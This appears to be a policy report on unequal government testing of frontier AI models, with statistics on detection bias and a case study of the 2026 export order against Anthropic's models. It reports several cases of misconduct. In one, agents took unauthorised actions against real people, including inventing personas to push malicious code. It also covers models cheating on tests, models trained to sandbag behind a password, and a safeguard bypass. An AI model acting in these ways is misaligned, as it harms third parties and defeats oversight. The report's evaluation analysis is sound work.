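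The public accounts still differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI said its models were looking for solutions to the benchmark, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. More importantly for the lawsuit, the accounts are better evidence of what happened than of what OpenAI should have expected. Judging what it should have expected requires knowing about earlier test results, staff warnings and decisions about how to isolate the agents, most of which would be in OpenAI's internal records. CAISI may know some of this from two years of testing OpenAI's models, but nothing public suggests that it has shared what it knows with California.

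OpenAI could argue that the danger was hard to foresee, since agents in UK AISI's own tests took unauthorised actions against real people and systems only days later. The state could answer that a leading developer should have expected such a common problem.

If the case goes ahead, California's lawyers could demand emails and system logs and question employees under oath. They might learn more about OpenAI than federal testers do, because CAISI's published work is on models rather than company records. But they would get this information months after the break-in, and from only one developer. The state could bring the case partly because the incident became public in such detail, and it would have had much less evidence if a developer had kept a similar break-in secret.

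The main forms of access compare as follows:

| Government | Legal basis | Depth | Timing | Developers reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: CAISI | Voluntary agreements; none needed for public models | Questions, often with safeguards reduced or off; weights of open models | Before and after release; Chinese models after | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI; Chinese developers without their help |
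| US: review under the June order | Voluntary | Classified tests of hacking ability | Up to 30 days, before trusted partners get the model | Closed models only; no official list of participants |
| US: Pentagon | Contracts | Acceptance tests and daily use | Before installation and during use | Eight suppliers with classified agreements |
| Britain: UK AISI | Voluntary agreements | Questions, sometimes with filters off; some details of safeguards and internal monitors | Often before release; Mythos 5.1 withheld at launch | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft; xAI and Meta undisclosed |
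| EU: AI Office | AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Documents, model access and source code | Reports from code signatories by market launch; evaluations on demand | Any developer placing a general-purpose model on the EU market |
| California | SB 53 | Documents only | At release; internal-use summaries about every three months; incidents within 15 days | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
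| New York | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Documents only | Incidents within 72 hours | Large frontier developers |

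## How unequal testing distorts judgments of risk

When a government tests some developers' models more thoroughly than others', detection bias can make the most heavily tested models look the most dangerous. Officials who treat a longer list of faults as proof of greater danger will therefore tend to penalise the developers that gave them more access.

### The arithmetic of detection

The number of flaws that examiners can expect to find is

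expected findings = N × p,

where N is the number of flaws in the model and p is the chance of detecting each one.

Suppose models A and B have 10 flaws each. Examiners test A in depth and find 6, but they see only the public version of B and find 2. A then appears to have three times as many flaws as B.

If the examiners knew both detection rates, they could correct for this by dividing each count by its rate, which gives 10 flaws for both models (6 / 0.6 and 2 / 0.2). But they rarely know the rate for a shallow test, because measuring it would take the deeper test they couldn't run. Suppose they know only that it is between 10% and 40%. They would then expect to find two flaws in a model that has anywhere from 5 (2 / 0.4) to 20 (2 / 0.1). Model B could therefore have anywhere from half to twice as many flaws as model A, and the examiners can't tell from the counts of 6 and 2 which model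 has more.

Chance widens the range further. Even if the shallow test detects exactly 20% of flaws on average, it will find none of model B's ten flaws about 11% of the time, and four or more about 12% of the time.

The formula also assumes that the chance of finding a flaw doesn't depend on how many others there are. This assumption can fail when the searcher is itself an AI model. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested how well language models find security holes in code. One model found 91% of the holes in C programs that had one each, but only 39% in programs that had nine, so nine times as many holes produced fewer than four times as many findings. Testers who rely on such tools could underestimate risk most for the models with the most flaws.

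### Hospitals that look harder find more

Medical researchers call this problem surveillance bias. Blood clots after surgery are a common measure of hospital quality in the United States, but many clots go unnoticed without a scan. *Evaluation of surveillance bias* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) compared about 2,800 American hospitals. The quarter that scanned least did 32 scans per 1,000 surgical patients and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000. The quarter that scanned most did 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots, after adjustment for how sick the patients were.

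Hospitals with more accreditations and other signs of quality gave preventive treatment slightly more often than the rest, yet they recorded more clots (6.4 per 1,000, against 4.8 in the lowest-quality group). A patient who chose a hospital for its low clot rate could easily have ended up at one that gave preventive treatment less often. Doctors scan patients who already have symptoms, which may explain some of the link between scans and clots, but it would not explain why the higher-quality hospitals had higher clot rates.

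A review by Mohan, Guru and colleagues (2026), *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, found an even wider spread. It pooled studies of patients with severe brain injuries who were taking drugs to prevent clots. The share with a recorded clot ranged from 5.5% to 20.7%, depending on how intensively the hospitals screened. The review covers only six groups of patients, and the groups also differed in other ways, so screening may not explain the whole gap.

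Close surveillance can also reduce the real number of complications, because hospitals learn what they are doing wrong. *Beyond the operating room*, a review of infections after bowel surgery, reports that recorded infections rise when hospitals track them better, and that some studies found infections then fell slowly over years of monitoring. Similarly, an AI developer can fix the flaws that government testers report to it, so after a few years the most closely examined company might have both the longest record of faults and the safest models.

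### What a clean result is worth

Unequal testing also makes it hard to compare models in which nobody has found anything. If a model fails with probability f on each trial, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − f)ⁿ. To see what a clean record rules out, testers can look for the failure rate that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3 / n.

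If one model has no failures in 300 trials, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%, but if another has none in 30 trials, they can say only that its rate is below about 10%. A press release could truthfully say that both models passed every test. CAISI's test of safeguards, for instance, uses 30 malicious hacking requests, so a model that refused them all might still comply with nearly one in ten similar requests.

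The rarer a failure is, the more trials it takes to rule out. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that it takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to rule out 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence. AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would get through all 520 without a failure 59% of the time.

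Kaur still sees value in such tests. If a bad model produces a harm about 1% of the time, 520 requests without a failure are stronger evidence of safety than a single failure would be of danger. Public tests are adequate for common misbehaviour but far too small for rare catastrophes, which governments worry about most.

These figures assume independent trials, but test questions are often variations on a few templates. If 300 questions come in families of 25 and answers within each family are slightly correlated (0.1), they provide about as much information as 88 independent questions. The lowest failure rate that a test with no failures can rule out then rises from 1% to more than 3%.

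A test result applies only to requests like those in the test. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that testers who can only ask a model questions can't reliably estimate its risk if its bad behaviour depends on a trigger that is rare in tests and common in use. Suppose one test question in 10,000 contains the trigger. Testers who ask 1,000 questions will miss it about 90% of the time, but an attacker who knows the trigger can use it in every request. Asking more questions of the same sort helps very little, which is a reason to look inside the model or at how the developer trained it.

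### How access and effort change the results

The detection rate can vary greatly with the tester's budget. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) tested the same models with different limits on how many tokens (small pieces of text) they could process during a hacking task. It estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. One recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. For the best current models, the same increase raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14.

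In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), no model completed a simulated attack on a company network with a budget below 30 million tokens. The attack would take an expert about 20 hours. An agency that stopped at 10 million tokens would have reported that no model could complete the attack. In an earlier AISI study, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the person running the test needed no special skill. AISI reports that Irregular, a private company that tests models, also found higher success rates with larger budgets.

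Extra computing power does not improve results on every task. Every model reached its best score on a set of health questions within the usual budget, probably because a model can't check whether its medical advice is good, as it can check whether an attack works. Testers with little money may therefore judge medical answers fairly well but badly underestimate hacking ability. Extra computing power also helps newer models more, so low-budget tests miss the most about the models that governments most need to understand.

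The number of attempts matters for safeguards too. A model that gives in to a harmful request 1% of the time will look very safe if testers try once. If they try 392 times and count any success, they will get through about 98% of the time, since 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and describes a published study that compared one attack method given 392 tries with another given one. The paper also reports an 83% success rate from repeating 160 supposedly harmful requests up to 50 times each, without any jailbreak, on an old Meta model. Earlier researchers had reported 31% with a single try. The settings differed somewhat, and some of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using dating apps. Two agencies could likewise report very different figures for the same model and both call the figure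 its "attack success rate".

Scoring can also favour one company's models. Testers often use a program, usually another language model, to decide whether an answer was harmful. If α is the share of answers that really are harmful, the expected score is

measured rate = (true-positive rate × α) + (false-positive rate × (1 − α)).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of each of two models' answers are harmful, and an automatic scorer judges 80% of each model's answers correctly. The scorer misses more of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags more of the second's harmless ones, so it reports harmful-answer rates of 46% and 60%. Something like this happened with Anthropic's Claude 2.1, whose unusual way of refusing led automatic scorers to mark safe answers as harmful.

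There is less evidence on how much deeper access helps, and the best recent experiment had discouraging results. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether examiners could detect "sandbagging", in which a model hides what it can do. One team prepared five models, some of them trained to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify those models. It could read the models' answers and look at their internal activity but could not retrain them. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing a model that was hiding its abilities and wrongly accusing all three harmless ones.

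With a further 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, the team got two out of five right. Retraining on a single correct example was enough to restore full performance in every model that had been sandbagging. But retraining sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the team couldn't tell which had been hiding abilities. Deep access was thus much more useful for finding out what a model could do than whether it had been deceptive. The experiment used only a few models, all built to fool the examiners, so the exact scores mean little for ordinary models.

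Access can vary within a single study. One part of UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined whether models reasoned about breaking the rules before they broke them. The institute left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of that part because it lacked full access to their reasoning. Readers of the published results could therefore learn something about how Anthropic's models reason about cheating, but not about how these two OpenAI models do.

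### UK AISI's 19 unauthorised actions

Fair comparisons are hard to make even when testers are open about what they did, as a UK AISI test shows. In July 2026, the institute gave AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network, with internet access and the developers' hacking filters turned off. Some of the agents targeted real people and organisations instead. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst episode, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real harm.

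Counted this way, Mythos 5 looks more than eight times as bad as GPT-5.6 Sol, and every other developer's models look fine. The number of runs gives a better basis for comparison:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Mythos 5 had only slightly more runs than GPT-5.6 Sol, so unequal testing explains little of the difference between them. A gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the runs were independent, but the probability is higher because they weren't. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, which left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The nine affected runs may be closer to two or three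 separate events. In some runs, the testers also worded the task wrongly, which led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going outside the rules. If Mythos 5 got more of those runs than the other models, its figure is too high.

Mythos 5 may still have been more prone to this behaviour, since it sometimes did this even with correct instructions. Anthropic said in its review of other incidents that it planned to assess the transcripts itself.

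The other five models had 44 runs between them, or about nine each on average. A model with no failures in nine independent runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 28%, higher than the rate observed for Mythos 5. So the result doesn't show that any one of them was safer. Weaker models may also have behaved better only because they gave up sooner or lacked the skill to attempt anything like what Mythos 5 did.

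The report provides no direct evidence about models that weren't in the test. UK AISI could turn off the filters because it is a trusted testing partner of the developers, so a company that had refused this access would not have appeared in the report. However, the behaviour doesn't seem to be limited to two companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed the following week that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed incidents of their own. The most reasonable guess is therefore that an untested model of similar ability might do the same under the same conditions.

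Those conditions were unusual. Willison (2026), a blogger who follows AI closely, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no hacking filters attacked real targets. The institute agrees that its set-up partly enabled the behaviour, and it can't yet say how likely it is elsewhere. The 19 actions are good evidence that these agents can behave this way, but poor evidence of how often customers will encounter such behaviour.

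The institute's study of cheating came closer to equal treatment. It counted how often models broke the rules of a hacking test, for example by searching the internet for the answer. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, each model had 475 runs. Here the OpenAI models did worse, with GPT-5.4 cheating in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, compared with 9.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The gaps are small, though, and chance could account for the one between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.7. The institute treats its figures as minimums because the automatic monitor may have missed some cases.

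The two results are compatible because they concern different models and different kinds of misbehaviour. But a newspaper would make Anthropic look worse if it covered only the July incident, or OpenAI look worse if it covered only the cheating study.

### Trusting the familiar and fearing the unknown

Officials can also make the opposite mistake and trust a supplier because they know it. They have met its engineers, used its model for months and seen it fix what they complained about. Some of this is evidence that the supplier deserves trust, especially if they have tested the model hard and found little, but a contract or a seat at a White House briefing is not. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability, and most tend to underestimate the worst a model could do. A familiar model that has passed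 a few such tests may therefore still be dangerous.

The framework for the June order reportedly leaves out open-weight models. Nolan reports that their developers worry customers will turn to closed models that seem "government-approved". Customers might reasonably prefer a model that somebody has examined, but only if the examination was good enough to have found a problem.

It is also a mistake to assume that an untested model must be dangerous. A lack of testing is a reason to stay uncertain, but by itself it is no reason to think the model more dangerous than before. Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and their test never raises a false alarm. If the test detects the ability 60% of the time and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 29%. If it detects the ability only 20% of the time and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 44%.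 With no test, the chance stays at 50%.

How officials arrive at the 50% matters more. They should base it on evidence such as how well the model does on public tests and how models of similar ability have behaved. The developer's country and its relations with the administration are poor substitutes, although a government may have other reasons to worry about a foreign supplier. A company's refusal to cooperate can be informative if it had a fair chance to accept. A lack of cooperation is much less informative when a small firm never heard how to apply or when the rules exclude an open-weight developer.

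A regulator may still want to be cautious about an untested model when a mistake could be catastrophic. Kaur shows how to do this without guessing about the developer's character. A regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds, should ask for evidence that shifts the odds toward safety by a factor of 100. Distinguishing a model that fails 0.5% of the time from one that fails 1% of the time to this standard takes 915 trials without a failure. If both failure rates are a tenth as high, it takes about 9,200. The regulator can ask every developer of a comparable model for the same evidence, and a developer that can't or won't provide it will at least know what is missing.

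### A protocol for comparable tests

The simplest remedy is to test every model at the same depth. If an agency can test one developer's model with its safeguards off but only the public version of another's, it can rank the models on their public versions alone and report the deeper findings separately. It should still use those findings to help the developer fix flaws and to warn the government about what models can do.

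Equal effort is harder to define than equal access. The UK AI Security Institute has capped models at 2.5 million tokens per task, which makes them easier to compare but understates what they can do. The cap may also hide more of a new model's ability than an old one's, since newer models make better use of extra tokens. The institute is working on one solution, which is to keep raising the token budget until the model stops solving harder tasks. All models then get the same stopping rule instead of the same amount of computing power. This costs more, and some of the newest models were still improving at the largest budgets the institute tried. If testers run out of money before a model stops improving, they can at least publish scores at several token budgets, so that readers can see whether performance was still rising.

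People who score the answers should not know which company made the model. An agency can remove names and obvious clues from the transcripts, mix the models together and have two people score a sample independently. Complete blinding is difficult because a model may mention its own name or have a recognisable style. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore also recommend checking the scorer's accuracy on each model separately. Taylor and colleagues' experiment suggests including some models known to be harmless as another safeguard. If the examiners accuse those too, their accusations against the other models deserve less weight.

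Testers can measure their detection rate on known flaws. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020), a paper on predicting security holes in software, describes planting flaws in a program and counting how many the testers find. An AI agency could do the same by training hidden faults into an open-weight model. If its usual test finds 12 of 20, then p is about 60% for faults of that kind, and the agency can use the formula at the start of this section. Kaur recommends a similar check with a model known to have the dangerous ability, and notes that developers often build such models but almost never report how well their tests do on them. Planted faults can make the detection rate look too high if they are easier to find than real ones.

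Published results should then carry a label that shows how hard the examiners looked. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents from frontier developers and found only one result that gave both the exact number of failures and the exact number of trials. The levels that Brundage and colleagues use, from black-box access to internal documents, would do for the line on access. With invented figures, the labels for two models might look like this:

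| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Pre-release, safeguards off | Public version |
| Access | Questions, retraining, internal records | Questions only |
| Testers' time | Six weeks | One week |
| Independent trials | 300 | 30 |
| Attempts per request | 1 | 1 |
| Failures | 0 | 0 |
| Highest failure rate consistent with the result | About 1% | About 10% |
| Share of planted flaws found | 60% | 20% |

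Both models have a perfect score, but a reader who sees the label could not fairly conclude that model B had proved as safe as model A, or more dangerous. None of the label's lines reveals a particular flaw or a working jailbreak, which should answer any objection from developers that a detailed label would help attackers.

### Two teams and the flaws neither found

If two teams search the same model separately, they can estimate how many flaws both of them missed. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 flaws are on both lists. The larger list includes 6 of the other team's 10 flaws, which suggests that the team behind it detects about 60% of flaws. If 12 is 60% of the total, there are 20 in all. In general,

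N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each team finds and m is the number in common. The teams have found 16 different flaws between them, so about 4 remain. Ecologists use the same method, known as the Lincoln index, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. *Vulnerability Forecasting* describes a version for software in which one team finds flaws and leaves them unfixed to see whether another finds them again.

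The method gives too low an estimate when both teams tend to find the same flaws. If they try the same public jailbreaks, their findings will overlap heavily however many subtler flaws exist. The estimate also leaves out flaws that the teams had no chance of finding. If the model has 20 flaws that questioning can reveal and 15 more that only retraining would bring out, two teams that only ask questions will estimate about 20 flaws instead of 35.

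The formula's estimate is too high when the teams divide up the work, for instance if one looks mainly at biology and the other at hacking. Their findings will then overlap little, even if together they have found nearly everything. With no overlap, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

The estimate is also unreliable because the numbers are small. If the teams had 4 flaws in common instead of 6, it would be 30, and with 8 it would be 15. The result therefore depends heavily on what counts as the same flaw. Two differently worded prompts may exploit a single weakness, and a broad definition of "the same" will make the model look safer. Teams should agree on a definition before they compare their lists.

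The model also has to stay the same during both searches. If the developer fixes the first team's findings before the second team starts, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is useless. *Vulnerability Forecasting* makes the same point about software that changes quickly. AI developers want to fix serious flaws immediately, but they can do so in the public version and keep an unchanged copy for the testers.

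CAISI and UK AISI could be the two teams for any developer that works with both. They would have to search separately and exchange lists only at the end, which is less efficient than sharing the work as they go. For open-weight models, they would not need the developer's permission.

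## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models as a test of fair enforcement

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut both down worldwide the same evening. The government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. American officials had been testing Anthropic's models for nearly two years, longer than they had tested most rivals' models, so the case helps show whether officials act against a company because its models are more dangerous or only because they know more about them.

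### From release to return

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that blocked requests about hacking and biology. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to selected organisations that defend computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

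Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to bypass the safeguards and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the bypass but also said he was concerned about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

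On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to provide either model to anybody abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

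Two weeks of intensive talks followed. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. He also allowed Anthropic to give it to its own foreign employees. His letter did not mention Fable 5. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* reports that other agencies had decided Fable 5 could safely return, but the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public got Fable 5 back the next day.

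### The two accounts

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account on X the day after the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports Sacks's claim that officials had told Anthropic about the bypass, that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called it no serious risk and refused to fix it, and that the government had then reluctantly imposed the controls. Sacks wrote that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", and denied that the controls were linked to its dispute with the Pentagon. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick's letter gave a different reason, the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models.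 A senior official says in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the company's response had damaged trust.

Anthropic said in a statement that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company had seen the bypass reveal a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. It argued that recalling every model over such a finding would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". People close to the company told reporters that it had never refused to fix the problem, that its executives were in touch with the White House within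 15 minutes, and that the government had approved Fable 5's release beforehand.

The accounts conflict over whether Anthropic refused to act, but both could be partly true. The company may have been willing to work on the bypass but unwilling to take the model down within 90 minutes. The claim of prior approval is also hard to assess. One source told Axios only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and the government had not objected. The voluntary review under the June executive order involves no formal approval, so the two sides may have understood the same conversations differently.

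### Could other models do the same?

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports Anthropic's own comparison of the model with others. With its safeguards bypassed, Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Less capable models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

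Anthropic had an obvious interest in concluding that the finding was unremarkable, but some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, saw Amazon's report because Anthropic shared it with her, and she told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also described the abilities in Amazon's report as not cutting-edge.

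If Anthropic's tests are right, the results in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But the tests don't show what attackers could have achieved with more effort. How much an attacker gains from bypassing safeguards depends on the model's abilities, and Anthropic itself described the model behind Fable 5's filters as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. The same bypass could therefore be more worrying in Fable 5 than in GPT-5.5, even if the first results were ordinary.

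Accounts conflict on the important question of whether the bypass gave access to those stronger abilities. Fox Business reports that it opened the model's full hacking abilities, while Anthropic says it exposed none unique to Mythos. According to Anthropic, its filters block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and the bypass let through only requests in that margin. Officials could have checked by trying the bypass on tasks that only a Mythos-level model can do, but it isn't publicly known whether they did.

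Digital Today, a South Korean outlet, reports that the administration had the NSA review Amazon's findings before acting. CAISI later tested both the original safeguards and the improved ones. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is awkward for the administration, because the original safeguards were in place when it issued the order. However, CAISI has not published its own assessment.

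It is even less clear whether officials ran the same test on another developer's model. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether the department had "evaluated all models against the same standard" and requested the results. The administration did not mention any such comparison in its public explanations in June. One official instead told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set.

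That could still be a fair distinction, since the earlier Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 in CAISI's July hacking scores. But this reasoning justifies the order by the model's overall ability, not the bypass, and officials already had that reason to ask for a delay before 9 June.

### The request to OpenAI

Less than two weeks after the order, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners at first. A source told Axios that they asked because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*). OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave about 20 companies access (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). The company said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

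CAISI then tested GPT-5.6 further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, says the company made "many changes" after exchanges with the administration (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of restriction | Binding order, with criminal and civil penalties | Request |
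| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Stated reason | Reported bypass; risk of foreign military use | "Mythos-like" ability |
| Contact beforehand | Testing before release; hours of talks before the order | About a month of previews |
| First users allowed | More than 100 US institutions (Mythos 5) | About 20 companies |
| Delay before general access | About 18 days (Fable 5) | 13 days |

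The GPT-5.6 case weakens the claim that the administration simply singled out Anthropic. OpenAI was on better terms with the government, yet it also had to hold back its strongest model for nearly as long. But officials may have made the request partly because sparing OpenAI so soon after the order would have looked like favouritism. OpenAI had also just seen what could happen to a company that resisted.

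Timing explains some of the difference in form. Before a launch, a developer can accept a request without taking anything away from its customers. Anthropic's customers lost a model they were already using, and some had automated work stop halfway through. However, officials had also seen Fable 5 before its release and could have asked Anthropic for a staged launch.

The administration's statements about approval are inconsistent. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. A week later, a White House official said of GPT-5.6 that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The June executive order does not require permission, but the Anthropic case had shown that the government could stop a release another way.

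### What export-control law allows

Export controls normally prevent companies from sending sensitive goods, software or technical information abroad without a licence. The Commerce Department can also tell a company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China.

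Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick's letter relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the Commerce Department to require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching foreign military intelligence. The order covered foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country.

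It is doubtful that using an AI model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department itself said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought the department lacked this power.

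The government's best reply is probably that access to a model could reveal some of its technology through distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The rules on deemed exports already exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

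The order's breadth is also hard to justify. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered every foreign national, including Britons and Canadians. It still let Americans use Fable 5, so an American criminal could have kept using the bypass if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality.

Some lawyers think the department had a better case than this suggests. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the department's authority plausible, because a model's answers might be controlled technology if they help somebody build or use a cyberweapon. But the letter restricted the models, not particular answers, and it did not identify the controlled items the models would help develop. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal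 ground".

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with developers in Canada, challenged the order in court in late June, according to *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026). The department lifted the controls about a week later, which removed much of the need for a ruling.

The power also works better against some models than others. It works against a closed American model because the developer can cut off access, but it would do little against a Chinese model such as Kimi K2.7, which Anthropic found could produce the same results. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them once they are public. So even if officials had tested every model equally, they could not have applied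 the same remedy to each.

### Four explanations

Officials may have acted because they knew more about Anthropic's model, because it was more dangerous, because relations with the company were hostile, or because they decided in haste. Each explanation makes different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Facts that fit | Facts that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater knowledge | The evidence comes from the government's own testing or use | The NSA had worked with Mythos since the spring and reportedly wanted controls before Fable 5's release | Amazon supplied the trigger; CAISI had known OpenAI's models for as long |
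| Greater danger | Officials restrict any model of similar ability, and relent when safeguards improve | GPT-5.6; the return of Fable 5 after a fix | Weaker models reproduced the reported results |
| Hostile relations | A friendlier company gets gentler treatment | Officials' comments; an order for Anthropic and a request for OpenAI | Earlier thaw; settlement within three weeks |
| Haste | Little notice, thin reasons, a poorly fitting law and an early reversal | The 90-minute deadline; the ban on Anthropic's own foreign staff | Officials had threatened export controls weeks before |

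The government knew a good deal about Mythos. TechSpot, citing *The Economist*, reports that Senator Mark Warner quoted the NSA's director, Joshua Rudd, as saying that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised exercise. This account is third-hand and doesn't cover Fable 5's safeguards. If it is accurate, though, it helps explain why a bypass that looked minor to Anthropic alarmed officials.

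Some of the government's knowledge came from Anthropic, which had spent months warning about the model's hacking abilities. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), argued that with these warnings the company had written the government's legal case for it. A developer with an equally powerful model might have avoided attention for longer by saying less. But greater knowledge can't fully explain the difference in treatment, because officials had tested OpenAI's earlier models for just as long and had previewed GPT-5.6 for a month.

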